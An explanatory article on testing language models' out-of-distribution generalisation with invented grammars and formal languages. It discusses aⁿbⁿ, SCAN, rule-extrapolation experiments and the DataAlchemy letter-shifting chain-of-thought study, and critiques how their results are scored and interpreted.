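# Invented grammars and small formal languages as tests of out-of-distribution generalisation in language models

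## Formal languages and the senses of out-of-distribution

Large language models learn by predicting the next word in text, and most tests of them use material similar to that text, such as exam questions, documents to summarise and programs in popular languages. A smaller line of research uses formal languages, which are sets of strings of symbols defined exactly by stated rules. A tester can invent one in a minute. Because a newly invented language did not exist during a model's training, researchers hope the model can answer correctly only by following the rules, not by remembering.

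In the simplest version, the tester puts the rules and a string in the prompt and asks whether the string belongs to the language. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this with rules written in meaningless names, such as "NT180 -> NT47 NT121", and requires the model to end its response with Yes or No. Suppose a model answers nearly all such questions correctly for a newly invented language that no existing text describes. Two people who accept its scores can still disagree about whether it has generalised beyond its training, because they may mean different things by "beyond".

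### Strings, grammars and derivations

*Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* (Fitch and Friederici, 2012) sets out the standard definitions for non-mathematicians. An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and a language is any set of such strings. Meaning is irrelevant to membership, so a formal language can contain "cat" and exclude "katze" without either string standing for an animal. A list of the strings is enough to specify a small language. An infinite language needs a grammar, which is a finite list of rewriting rules that generates all the strings of the language and no others.

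Here is a grammar with five rules:

- S → A B
- S → A C
- C → S B
- A → a
- B → b

The lower-case letters are terminal symbols. Finished strings consist of them, and no rule rewrites them. The capitals are nonterminal symbols, or category symbols: placeholders, a little like "noun phrase" in a school grammar. S is the start symbol. Each rule permits one to replace the symbol on the left of the arrow with the symbols on the right, and a derivation starts from S and applies one rule at a time until only terminals remain. For the string aabb this takes seven steps:

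S ⇒ A C ⇒ a C ⇒ a S B ⇒ a A B B ⇒ a a B B ⇒ a a b B ⇒ a a b b

Starting with S → A B gives ab. Applying S → A C and then C → S B turns S into A S B, which adds one a in front and one b behind, and we can repeat these two steps any number of times. So the language consists of all strings of one or more a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. Textbooks write it aⁿbⁿ.

Recognition is the reverse problem of deciding whether any derivation produces a given string. No derivation produces abab. S → A B yields only ab, which is too short, so a derivation would have to begin with S → A C. A supplies the first a, so C would have to produce bab. The only rule for C is C → S B, and B supplies the last b, so S would have to produce ba. But both rules for S put A first, and A can only become a, so every string S produces starts with a. Showing that aabb is in the language took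 one derivation, but showing that abab is not in it meant ruling out every possible derivation. This is easy with five rules, but when there are several hundred, many of them alternatives for rewriting the same symbol, most of the effort goes into searching for derivations.

Every rule above rewrites a single category symbol regardless of what surrounds it, which makes the grammar context-free. Regular grammars are more restricted, because the right-hand side of a rule may hold only one terminal, or one terminal followed by one category symbol. They correspond to finite-state machines, which read a string from left to right and have a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Such a machine can check that a string is any number of a's followed by any number of b's, but not that the two numbers match, so aⁿbⁿ is, as Fitch and Friederici put it, a textbook example of a language beyond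 regular grammars. If a machine has k states and is given strings of one a, two a's, and so on up to k + 1, at least two different counts must leave it in the same state, and it can't distinguish them from then on. If it accepts the first count of a's followed by the matching b's, it also wrongly accepts the second count followed by those same b's. Adding a stack, a memory in which only the most recent item is accessible, solves the problem because the machine can add an item for each a and remove one for each b.

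Strictly, the difference exists only when string length is unlimited. Any finite collection of strings is a regular language, since a big enough machine can list them all. A test that stops at fifty symbols therefore cannot prove that a model has the matching rule rather than a substitute that works up to that length.

Testers tend to prefer context-free languages because these allow nesting, such as brackets inside brackets in a program or clauses inside clauses in a sentence. They only approximate human language, however. According to Fitch and Friederici, most researchers in the field now place human languages slightly above the context-free level.

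### What counts as the training distribution

A model's training distribution is the probability distribution that produced its training examples. Test items are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different distribution. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) calls test data in-distribution if P(x, y) is the same in training and testing, and OOD otherwise, where x is an input and y is its correct answer. Since P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), the distribution can change through either factor. Under covariate shift, the frequencies of inputs, P(x), change while the relation between inputs and answers, P(y | x), stays the same. Under semantic shift, P(y | x) changes.

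Both kinds of shift are easy to produce with the five rules. Training a model on Yes/No questions about strings of up to ten symbols and testing it on strings of a hundred produces a covariate shift. Swapping two symbols in the third rule, so that it becomes C → B S, produces a semantic shift. S can now turn into A B S, and the language becomes the regular language ab, abab, ababab and so on. The right answer changes from No to Yes for abab and from Yes to No for aabb.

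A model that sticks to the answers from its training will get both strings wrong, but it would be odd to count this as a failure to generalise. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of more than 400 papers, point out that when the same example has contradictory labels in training and testing, it is unclear what good generalisation would be. A common remedy is to add a task indicator to the input, and putting the grammar in the prompt does this. The input is then a grammar plus a string, and the correct answer follows from it in the same way for every grammar, so the change of language becomes a covariate shift.

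Whether a newly invented language is a new task or a new input to an old one depends on what counts as an example. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes the usual training procedure as predicting the next word in a sequence. An example is then a stretch of text, and the whole prompt, including the rules, string and instructions, is one more text to continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats a benchmark as a distribution over not only prompts but also formats, scoring rules and judges. On this view, a different answer format or set of tools is a shift even if the questions stay the same.

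A string can be unseen in training without being out-of-distribution. Suppose someone generates training strings from the five rules by tossing a fair coin each time S has to be rewritten, so that aⁿbⁿ appears with probability 1/2ⁿ. The string with twenty of each letter has a probability of about one in a million. A training set of a thousand strings will almost certainly lack it, but it still belongs to the training distribution. If the same person discards every string longer than forty symbols, the string with twenty-one of each letter has probability zero, and a test made of such strings is out-of-distribution. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how the training data were generated, because the strings themselves don't show the difference.

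### Four senses of new

A test item may be a new string, a new language, a new kind of task, or a familiar task at greater length or size. An item can be new in one of these ways without being new in the others. Suppose a model was trained only on Yes/No questions about the five-rule grammar, using strings of up to ten symbols, with aaabbb held back.

| Test prompt | String | Language | Kind of task | Length |
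| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five rules; does aaabbb belong? | new | familiar | familiar | familiar |
| Five rules; do fifty a's and fifty b's belong? | new | familiar | familiar | new |
| Third rule changed to C → B S; does aabb belong? | familiar | new | familiar | familiar |
| Five rules; write out the derivation of aabb | familiar | familiar | new | familiar |

The last column could equally refer to the grammar. Going from five rules to five hundred also increases size, as does adding steps to a derivation.

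For a commercial model, which has learned from a large part of the web, the entries would change. The language aⁿbⁿ is in the textbooks, so a question about aabb is probably old in every sense. Replace the five rules with a few dozen random ones and the language is new. The exercise is not: "here is a grammar, here is a string, does the one generate the other?" is a standard problem in computer science courses, and the web holds plenty of worked solutions. It is possible to go the other way too, and pose an unfamiliar kind of question about a familiar language. One could ask for the smallest edit to the five rules that lets abab in and keeps aabb out. (Swapping the two symbols in the third rule does it.)

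Hupkes and colleagues sort generalisation tests differently, into compositional, structural, task, language, domain and robustness types. Their "task" type is close to the third sense above, and their "language" type refers to human languages, as when a model learns a task from English examples and then has to do it in Japanese. They treat length as one of many properties by which a researcher can divide data, for instance by putting all the longer sentences in the test set. Researchers disagree about which kind of newness should be called out-of-distribution, and much of the argument about invented languages depends on the answer.

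### Why testers like explicit rules

With a grammar, an ordinary program can work out the right answer, so the test doesn't need human graders or a second model as judge. Finlayson, Richardson and colleagues (2022) chose regular expressions (a compact notation for regular languages, familiar from search tools) for *What Makes Instruction Learning Hard?* because whether a string matches is always well defined and a fast algorithm can check it. By contrast, in another kind of test, a model reads a grammar book for a little-known human language and then translates into that language. Petty and colleagues call this design innovative but note that the translations are hard to verify.

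Testers can also adjust a problem's difficulty by changing the size of the grammar or the length of the string. Standard algorithms for context-free recognition take time proportional to G · ℓ³, where G is the number of rules and ℓ is the length of the string. Doubling the number of rules doubles the work, and doubling the string's length multiplies it by eight. Testers therefore know beforehand roughly how much harder a change will make the problem, which is rarely true of exam questions.

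The supply of test items is also practically unlimited. Petty and colleagues draw rules at random from all those that rewrite one category symbol as two. With ten category symbols besides S, there are 11 × 10 × 10 = 1,100 such rules, and more than 10⁴² ways to pick twenty of them. Many of these grammars differ only in the names of their symbols, but more than 10³⁵ remain after merging those. A new draw will almost certainly match nothing in anyone's training data, which strongly protects against contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in the training data.

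A new grammar need not define a new language. For example, the rules S → a S b and S → a b look unlike the five-rule grammar but generate exactly the same strings. A more serious problem is that a model can get the right answer through a shortcut, which an exact answer key can't detect. Of the 64 six-letter strings over a and b, only aaabbb is in the language, and 57 of the other 63 contain "ba". A model that rejects every string containing "ba" and accepts the rest would correctly accept aaabbb and reject about 90 per cent of the wrong strings, without any counting. This shortcut fails on wrong strings that are one edit away from a right one, such as aaabb, and the software of Petty and colleagues has an option to produce them.

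### Novelty without access to the training data

The ideal way to check whether a language is new to a model is to search the model's training data, but outsiders cannot do this for commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen AI companies on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which release their models' weights, averaged 30, so companies that offer downloadable models are not necessarily more transparent.

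European law now requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose a little about their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum they must publish, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the research group AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), gives most of the summaries it found a C for transparency and a C- to D for usefulness. Most developers mention Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used, and none lists the websites it crawls itself. Even a good summary would not let anyone search the training data for a particular grammar.

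Testers therefore infer that a language is new. The best evidence is that it was drawn at random from an astronomically large set. It is also good evidence if the language appeared only after the model's training ended. Tests with obscure programming languages rely on rarity on the web, which is weaker evidence. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for cases where researchers assume a difference between training and test data without verifying it, and lack of access to the training data is one of the reasons they give. For random grammars, it is very safe to assume that the model has not seen the particular grammar and string. But testers still don't know how many other grammars, recognition exercises and parsing programs the model learned from, so they cannot conclude that the kind of task is new.

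The alternative to using commercial models is to train a small model from scratch. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, remark that truly out-of-distribution data is hard to define for models trained on such a massive scale, so they begin with a toy model. Researchers who choose all of a model's training data know what is outside it. However, a small model trained on narrow data may behave quite unlike a large one.

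### Stated rules and inferred rules

The tests described so far give the model the rules. A tester can instead show only examples, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb, and ask whether aaaabbbb belongs to the same language. Finlayson and colleagues formalise this distinction by pairing each task with an instruction and a set of solved examples. In what they call instruction learning, the model is trained on some tasks with their instructions and examples, then tested on a new task with only the instruction and an input. Learning from examples is the limiting case in which the instruction is empty. The opposite limit is prompting an existing model with instructions alone, which, they note, requires the model to understand the language of the instructions already. A test with stated rules thus always relies on something familiar to the model, if only the convention that an arrow means "replace".

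A stated rule determines every answer, but a finite set of examples always fits more than one rule. The strings ab, aabb and aaabbb fit aⁿbⁿ, but they also fit "any a's followed by any b's", "equally many a's and b's in any order", and the language that contains only those three strings. Unlike aⁿbⁿ, the first of these alternatives admits aab, the second admits abab, and the third excludes aaaabbbb. Counterexamples narrow the choice (labelling abab as invalid rules out the second alternative) but never leave only one rule. The tester's answer key assumes that the model will settle on the rule the tester had in mind, which is usually the one people find simplest.

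If the prompt states the rules, a wrong answer therefore means that the model misread or misapplied them. If the prompt gives only examples, the model may instead have correctly applied a different rule that fits the examples equally well. Right answers are also harder to interpret when the prompt includes examples. Petty and colleagues intend their test for zero-shot use, with the rules and no solved examples, because examples might let a model pick up on superficial differences between strings that belong to the language and strings that don't, like the "ba" shortcut above. Scores could then rise even though the model follows the rules no better.

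The examples can also be the training data rather than part of the prompt. A researcher can train a small model only on strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, without giving it a rule, and then have it continue a string that starts with ba. No string in the language starts that way, so the training examples don't determine what should come next.

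## Completing strings that break a rule of the training language

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a task in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as JUMP JUMP. A small grammar generates all 20,910 commands, and each has exactly one correct translation. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry forward a memory of fixed size. The scores depended on how they split the commands between training and testing. With a random split, the best network translated 99.8 per cent of the test commands correctly. When the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 to 48, the best score was 20.8 per cent. In another split, the training set contained "jump" only on its own but other verbs in all their combinations, and the best network translated 1.2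 per cent of commands like "jump twice" correctly. The same test with "turn left" gave 90.3 per cent, probably because the left-turn action also occurs in the translations of many other commands, such as "walk left".

Later methods reached high scores by changing what the model sees before the test. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a Transformer on many small tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing. Its error rate on the "jump" split was 0.22 per cent, against 99.27 per cent with ordinary training, but it still failed every command in the length split. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) reached 99.7 per cent on the length split without any training. They showed an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family how to break long commands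 into shorter ones and gave it 14 worked translations. With the worked translations alone, the model scored 16.2 per cent. Both methods succeeded partly by making the test less out-of-distribution. Zhou and colleagues intended their 14 examples to cover the meaning of every SCAN command, and Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works when a new task falls within the distribution of the training tasks.

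### Prompts that no training string begins with

In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) study languages whose strings must obey two rules. The strings of aⁿbⁿ, for example, are those that have as many a's as b's and have every a before every b. They train a small model from scratch on such strings, then give it a prompt that makes one of the rules impossible to keep. If the completed string still obeys the other rule, they call the result rule extrapolation. These prompts have no guaranteed right answer, whereas every SCAN test command has one because the rules that translate the training commands also translate the test commands.

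The prompt bbaab has a's after b's, which no continuation can fix, but the model can still balance its three b's and two a's. Any ending with one more a than b's counts as a success. For example, adding one a gives bbaaba, with three of each letter, and adding aab gives four of each. Stopping immediately or adding only another b counts as a failure.

The training data can't determine how a model should continue bbaab, because no string in the language begins that way. The probability of the next symbol is the probability of the prompt with that symbol added, divided by the probability of the prompt, and for bbaab both are zero. The training loss doesn't determine the continuation either, because it depends only on the probabilities the model gives to symbols in the training strings. Two models that agree on every prompt that can occur in the language have the same training loss, and the same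 test loss on any number of new strings from the same source, even if after bbaab one always writes a and the other always writes b.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Position*, the forerunner of this work, with Transformers trained on aⁿbⁿ. After ordinary training, the models completed 43.7 per cent of prompts that broke the language's rule with equal numbers of a's and b's, averaged over twenty runs. Models trained with additional examples of such prompts followed by unbalanced endings scored 0 per cent, while those given examples with balanced endings scored 83 per cent. Yet the losses on ordinary test strings were almost the same in all three cases, at 0.022, 0.022 and 0.020. The 43.7 per cent must therefore come from inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

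This kind of test is out-of-distribution in a stricter sense than any other test with invented languages. The researchers know the training distribution exactly, and the prompt has probability zero in it. The same is true of SCAN's longer commands and of test questions in DataAlchemy, a later letter-shifting experiment. In those tests, however, the tester's rules still determine the correct answer, whereas the distribution that generated the training data does not define any continuation of bbaab.

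Commercial models learn from such varied text that few prompts have a probability of exactly zero. Reizinger and colleagues prove a weaker result that is more relevant to these models. For one family of artificial training data, they start with a distribution that gives correct answers once the prompt contains enough solved examples. They then construct a second distribution that is arbitrarily close to the first, by the standard measure of difference between distributions, but gives wrong answers to such prompts. This is possible because long prompts in that exact format are so rare that changing their answers barely affects the average. A very low loss therefore doesn't determine how a model behaves on rare prompts either.

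### Six languages and five architectures

Mészáros and colleagues tested whether rule extrapolation is unique to Transformers, which can look back at all earlier symbols at each step. They compared the Transformer with a simple linear model, the LSTM (a recurrent network from 1997), its recent extension xLSTM, and Mamba, a state space model that, like a recurrent network, updates a running summary of the input so far. The six languages include two that no context-free grammar can generate. These are context-sensitive, meaning that their rules may depend on surrounding symbols.

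For each architecture, the table gives the percentage of impossible prompts whose completions obeyed the rule that could still be kept. "Chance" is a model that picks every symbol at random.

| Language (type) | Rule still possible | Chance | Linear | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b, then any string with an even number of a's (regular) | even number of a's | 50.0 | 50.0 | 86.2 | 67.9 | 59.1 | 44.5 |
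| b's, then an even number of a's (regular) | even number of a's | 50.0 | 51.3 | 100 | 100 | 95.9 | 6.7 |
| aⁿbⁿ (context-free) | equal numbers | 15.4 | 27.5 | 37.6 | 43.8 | 29.6 | 65.7 |
| nested and [ ] (context-free) | square brackets pair up and nest | 12.7 | 0 | 54.3 | 68.9 | 64.4 | 98.0 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ (context-sensitive) | equal numbers | 0.3 | 0 | 6.8 | 11.6 | 9.9 | 18.7 |
| paired and [ ], nesting optional (context-sensitive) | square brackets pair up | 12.7 | 0 | 100 | 76.7 | 68.4 | 98.0 |

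The Transformer has the best score on three of the four harder languages and is a close second on the fourth. On the regular languages, which are formally the simplest, it does worse than chance. Mészáros and colleagues suggest this is because both regular languages require telling odd counts from even ones, which earlier work found hard for Transformers. Making the model larger did not help. The Transformer also failed on prompts that broke no rule, keeping the number of a's even in only 39 and 16 per cent of cases. Its low scores on these two languages are weak evidence about extrapolation, since it had not reliably learned the rule.

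The averages also hide large differences between runs. On the first language, the Transformer's five runs averaged 44.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 46 points, so some must have scored very high and others close to zero. The researchers report the highest accuracy rather than the final one, because small changes in loss can accompany large changes in behaviour, and they count only completions that the model ended itself. The ranking also depends on how each next symbol is chosen. These figures come from always taking the most probable symbol. When the researchers instead sampled each symbol from the model's probabilities, the LSTM did best overall.

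The bracket scores are high, but the task may be easy. Each prompt starts with ")[" and continues with brackets that already match. Nothing added later can fix the stray ")", and the model only has to close the "[" with "]" and stop. Every training string also required closing open brackets.

The test prompts for aⁿbⁿ come from the 256 possible strings of eight a's and b's. Five of these, from aaaaaaaa to aaaabbbb, either belong to the language or can begin a string that does, which leaves 251 prompts that break its rule. A model that always stops immediately would get 69 of them right, or 27.5 per cent, because 69 already contain four of each letter. The linear model did this, and Mamba scored only two percentage points more.

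Another possible habit is to write b's while the a's outnumber the b's, and otherwise stop. Once the first b has appeared, the training strings require nothing else. This habit would balance 158 of the 251 prompts, or 62.9 per cent, and fail on all those with too many b's, such as bbaab. The best of the twenty ordinary runs by Reizinger and colleagues also scored 62.9 per cent, and the Transformer's average in the table is close to that. The match doesn't prove the models worked this way, but it means a score in the sixties is not good evidence of a general rule about equal numbers. Separate scores for prompts with too many a's and prompts with too many b's would distinguish this habit from the general rule.

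### Fourteen people

For comparison, Mészáros and colleagues gave a short online questionnaire to fourteen people. The participants saw three complete strings from a language, then finished several beginnings that no valid string could have "as you see fit". They kept the number of a's even in 65.4 per cent of answers for the first regular language, and made the numbers of a's and b's equal in 41.5 per cent for aⁿbⁿ. The LSTM did better on the regular language and the Transformer did better on aⁿbⁿ. The researchers offer this only as a rough intuition, but the results may not support even that. The five prompts for the regular language were aba, abba, abaaba, abab and aaba, and all but the last already have an even number of a's, so a participant who left every answer blank, as the instructions allowed, would have scored 80 per cent.

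The three examples for that language, baba, baa and babbaaa, also fit the rule "start with b and end with a". Someone who followed that rule and turned abab into ababa would be marked wrong for a sensible answer. The models were trained on far more examples, with 15,000 strings for this language and all 128 strings of up to 256 symbols for aⁿbⁿ. The pilot still suggests that people don't automatically treat equal numbers of a's and b's as the rule to preserve.

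### What an ideal learner would do

Mészáros and colleagues also ask how a rational learner should complete an impossible prompt. They start from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every explanation a computer program could express. Each explanation starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program, so an explanation that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. The method then multiplies each weight by the probability of the data under that explanation, and uses the new weights to average the explanations' predictions.

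The original method handles a single sequence, so one would have to join the training data and the prompt. Mészáros and colleagues keep them separate. In their version, an explanation specifies what comes next after every prompt, including those that break the training language's rules. Only the training data change the weight given to each explanation. To continue bbaab, the learner combines the predictions of all the explanations according to their weights, and the simplest ones that fit the training strings dominate.

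In ordinary Solomonoff induction, the starting weights matter less as data accumulate. Here they always matter, because explanations that differ only on prompts that cannot occur in the training language fit any amount of training data equally well. These weights depend on program length, which depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. A language with a built-in instruction for comparing two counts may favour different completions from one without it. It is not obvious that "keep the numbers equal" has a shorter program than "write b's while the a's outnumber them, otherwise stop". The method is also uncomputable, so nobody can run it to see which completion it favours. Mészáros and colleagues present it as a guide to building and judging practical models, and only conjecture that models closer to it would extrapolate rules better.

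The researchers have some evidence that real models favour simplicity. During training on aⁿbⁿ, a Transformer first raised the probability of all strings with the a's before the b's, and only later narrowed this to strings with equal numbers of each. The researchers argue that the ordering rule is simpler, which is plausible, since checking it requires remembering only whether a b has appeared. But the order in which a model learns two rules that both hold in training doesn't show which one it will follow when it can't follow both.

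### Whether one completion is right

The scoring assumes that having equal numbers of a's and b's is one of the rules of aⁿbⁿ. As Mészáros and colleagues acknowledge, one can divide the same language into rules in several equivalent ways. For example, aⁿbⁿ is also exactly the set of strings that follow an order rule, that every a comes before every b, and a mirror rule, that the first letter differs from the last, the second from the second-last, and so on. Adding a to bbaab makes the numbers equal, but the result, bbaaba, breaks the mirror rule because its second and second-last letters are both b. The shortest ending that satisfies the mirror rule is baa, which gives bbaabbaa. Even if a model were trained on every string of the language, it could not learn which pair of rules the tester had in mind.

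A prompt such as abbb doesn't yet break the order rule, because its only a comes before its b's, but no ending can satisfy both that rule and the rule that there are as many a's as b's. A model can add aa, which makes the numbers equal but puts a's after b's, or stop, which keeps the order but leaves the numbers unequal. The test counts adding aa as rule extrapolation and stopping as a failure, though nothing in the training data ranks one rule above the other.

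This is close to a philosophical puzzle from Saul Kripke, which Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*. Kripke imagined someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. That person's answers fit both addition and "quus", an operation that equals addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The answers alone therefore can't show that 68 plus 57 should be 125. Barman and colleagues conclude that success on any finite set of out-of-distribution items doesn't establish that a model has the general rule.

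Kripke himself replied that a community's practice of correcting people settles which answer counts as right. This works for addition, and fairly well for SCAN, where any English speaker can say what "jump twice" means. But there is no such practice for continuing bbaab, so one can accept that 125 is the right sum and still deny that bbaab has a right ending.

A test can have a right answer even when the training data fit more than one rule. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 79 Transformers that learned to turn English statements into questions. The training sentences fitted two rules equally well: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary. The rules give different questions for a sentence like "the dog that has barked is asleep", where English requires "is the dog that has barked asleep?" All the models were perfect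 on the training distribution, but on sentences where the rules differ they fell into two groups, one for each rule. The group that moved the first auxiliary can fairly be called wrong, because English speakers use the other rule. With bbaab, a similar split would show only that different training runs can produce models that follow different rules.

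## Chain-of-thought in a letter-shifting task trained from scratch

Language models often solve multi-step problems more reliably when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Researchers disagree about whether a model that does this is following a general procedure or imitating solutions from its training. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that it is imitating. They created DataAlchemy, an environment in which a model learns only from letter puzzles, so they know exactly what its training data contained. They can also see from the written steps where a solution went wrong.

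### Two operations on four letters

Each puzzle consists of a string of four letters and the labels of two operations to apply in order. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, continuing from A after Z. F2 rotates the string by one position, so that the first letter moves to the end. (The paper's formal definition of F2 rotates the other way, but the training examples it prints go in this direction.) For ABCD, the four possible pairs work out as follows:

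- F1, F1: ABCD → NOPQ → ABCD
- F2, F2: ABCD → BCDA → CDAB
- F1, F2: ABCD → NOPQ → OPQN
- F2, F1: ABCD → BCDA → OPQN

Applying F1 twice restores the original string, because two shifts of 13 add up to 26, the length of the alphabet. F1 F2 and F2 F1 always give the same answer, but through different intermediate strings.

A training example contains the string and both labels, then the intermediate string and the remaining label, then the answer. The model has to infer from examples what the labels mean. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 strings for each pair of operations. The standard model is a Transformer with about 68,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

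### New combinations of known operations

The table gives the percentage of test puzzles for which the model wrote the correct intermediate step, the correct answer, and both. F3, which a later version of the paper added, reverses the string.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Step | Answer | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 F1 | F1 F1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
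| F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| F2 F3, F3 F2, F2 F2 | F3 F3 | 100 | 9.19 | 9.19 |
| F2 F3, F3 F2, F3 F3 | F2 F2 | 6.66 | 10.25 | 6.66 |
| F2 F3 | F3 F2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the training data included both operations in both positions, but never F1 followed by F1. Given ABCD, the model correctly writes NOPQ. According to Zhao and colleagues, it then continues as if the pair were F1 F2, which would give OPQN instead of ABCD. They trace the few correct answers to strings such as ANAN, for which both pairs give the same result. The 26 strings of this kind make up 0.006 per cent of the total, which rounds to the 0.01 in the table. A model that performed one shift and one rotation regardless of the labels would get exactly this score.

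The fourth row shows the opposite mismatch, where the steps are wrong but the answer is right. A model trained only on F1 F2 performs the steps in that order even when the prompt has F2 F1, and still reaches the right answer because both orders give the same result. Order does matter for rotation and reversal, since ABCD becomes ADCB if the rotation comes first and CBAD if the reversal does. In the test that used these two operations, none of the answers were correct.

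The scores of 9 and 10 per cent with F3 are low, but slightly above what a model could reach by only copying pairs from its training. Those pairs give the same answer as the test pair for at most 7.5 per cent of strings, so the model may occasionally have combined the operations correctly.

Some of the other failures are not very informative. A model trained only on F2 F2 scored 0 per cent on F1 F1, which Zhao and colleagues classify as the most out-of-distribution case. The label F1 never appeared in that model's training, so nothing in the training data showed what it meant. Another model, trained only on F1 F2, also scored 0 per cent on F1 F1. Given HUSP, it wrote UHFC with F2 still to be applied, then answered HFCU instead of the correct HUSP. This model's training examples did show what F1 does, but every prompt had the same two labels, so the model could solve them all while ignoring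 the labels. The tests of models trained on three pairs are fairer, because those models had to use the labels to solve their training examples.

### New letters, lengths and formats

The model also scored 0 per cent when the test strings put familiar letters in new orders, and when they used letters missing from the training strings. In one test, the training strings contained only A to M and the test strings only N to Z. Given NNNQ with F2 F1, the model got the rotation step wrong, writing AACE instead of NNQN before it applied F1. It couldn't have known what F1 does to an N, but rotation only moves the first letter to the end, which doesn't require knowing anything about the letters. This failure therefore counts against the idea that the model had learned a general rotation rule.

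After training on four-letter strings, the model got no strings of two, three, five or six letters right. For IGLLQ with F1 F2, it answered TYYV instead of TYYDV, which is the correct answer for only the first four letters, IGLL. Padding the training examples with blanks didn't help, but packing several puzzles together and cutting the text into segments did, probably because the model then saw a range of lengths. Models trained on two operations also failed on puzzles with one or three, and improved only as the researchers added such puzzles to the training data.

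In the format tests, Zhao and colleagues randomly inserted meaningless symbols into the prompt, or deleted or replaced parts of it. Insertions hurt performance most. Changes to the letters and operation labels had the largest effect, while changes elsewhere rarely affected the result. Part of this decline would occur with any solver, because replacing a letter with noise removes information needed to solve the task.

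### Repair with a few examples

The researchers then trained the models further (fine-tuning) on a few examples of the missing pair. A share of 0.015 per cent was enough for the models to handle that pair. This is about 70 puzzles if the share refers to all 456,976 strings.

Zhao and colleagues call fine-tuning a patch that slightly enlarges the range of familiar problems without producing real generalisation. But 70 solved puzzles can't supply the answers to hundreds of thousands of others, so the model must have picked up a rule that applies to strings it had not seen with that pair. Even for a new F1, 70 puzzles contain 280 letters, enough to show the shift of each letter about ten times. The fine-tuning result therefore fits a model that generalises well to new strings but poorly to new combinations of labels.

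Larger models had the same difficulty. The researchers trained models with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch, and also fine-tuned Meta's Llama3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on the puzzles. Both fine-tuned models scored 100 per cent on familiar pairs. On new combinations of known operations, Llama scored 8.52 per cent and Qwen 0.01 per cent, and on the harder shifts both scored 0. After fine-tuning on two operations, neither could solve puzzles with one, and only Qwen solved any with three (0.26 per cent). At a noise level of 5 per cent, Llama scored 32.3 per cent and Qwen 10 per cent.

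These tests show that the failure isn't limited to tiny models, but they are narrow. The fine-tuning used about 3 million examples (24,000 steps of 128), all in one rigid format with unexplained labels. The tests show that this training doesn't teach a large model to combine the labels freely, but not whether the same model could shift and rotate letters if the prompt explained the operations.

### A bound that cannot predict the failures

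Zhao and colleagues support their interpretation with a theorem that limits how large a model's average error on test data can be:

test error ≤ training error + 2B · TV + B · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

B is the largest possible loss on one example, n is the number of training examples, and the inequality is supposed to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. TV is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same set of examples under the two distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

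Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, so B = 1. When the TV distance is one half or more, the middle term is at least 1, and the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is at most 100 per cent, which is always true. The bound is this loose partly because it includes an unnecessary factor of 2. The proof uses an inequality for quantities between −B and B, but a loss lies between 0 and B, which is half that range, so B · TV is enough.

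Even the improved version of the theorem allows any error rate from 0 to 100 per cent when the distance is 1, as it is in every test with an unseen pair. If F1 F1 never occurs in training and always occurs in the test, the set of F1 F1 puzzles has probability 0 in the training distribution and 1 in the test distribution. The same holds for any test entirely in a language absent from the training data. A large upper limit on error would not predict failure, since a model that answered every question correctly would also satisfy it.

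In the fine-tuning experiment, if 0.015 per cent of the training examples come from the new pair, the total variation distance falls from 1 to 0.99985. The limit therefore hardly changes, but the model goes from failing the test to solving it. Total variation measures how much two distributions overlap, so it doesn't show whether the training examples contain the information needed to solve the test.

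The last term has a separate flaw. The inequality behind it applies to a model chosen independently of the n examples, but training fits the model to those examples. A valid version needs another term for the variety of models that training could have produced.

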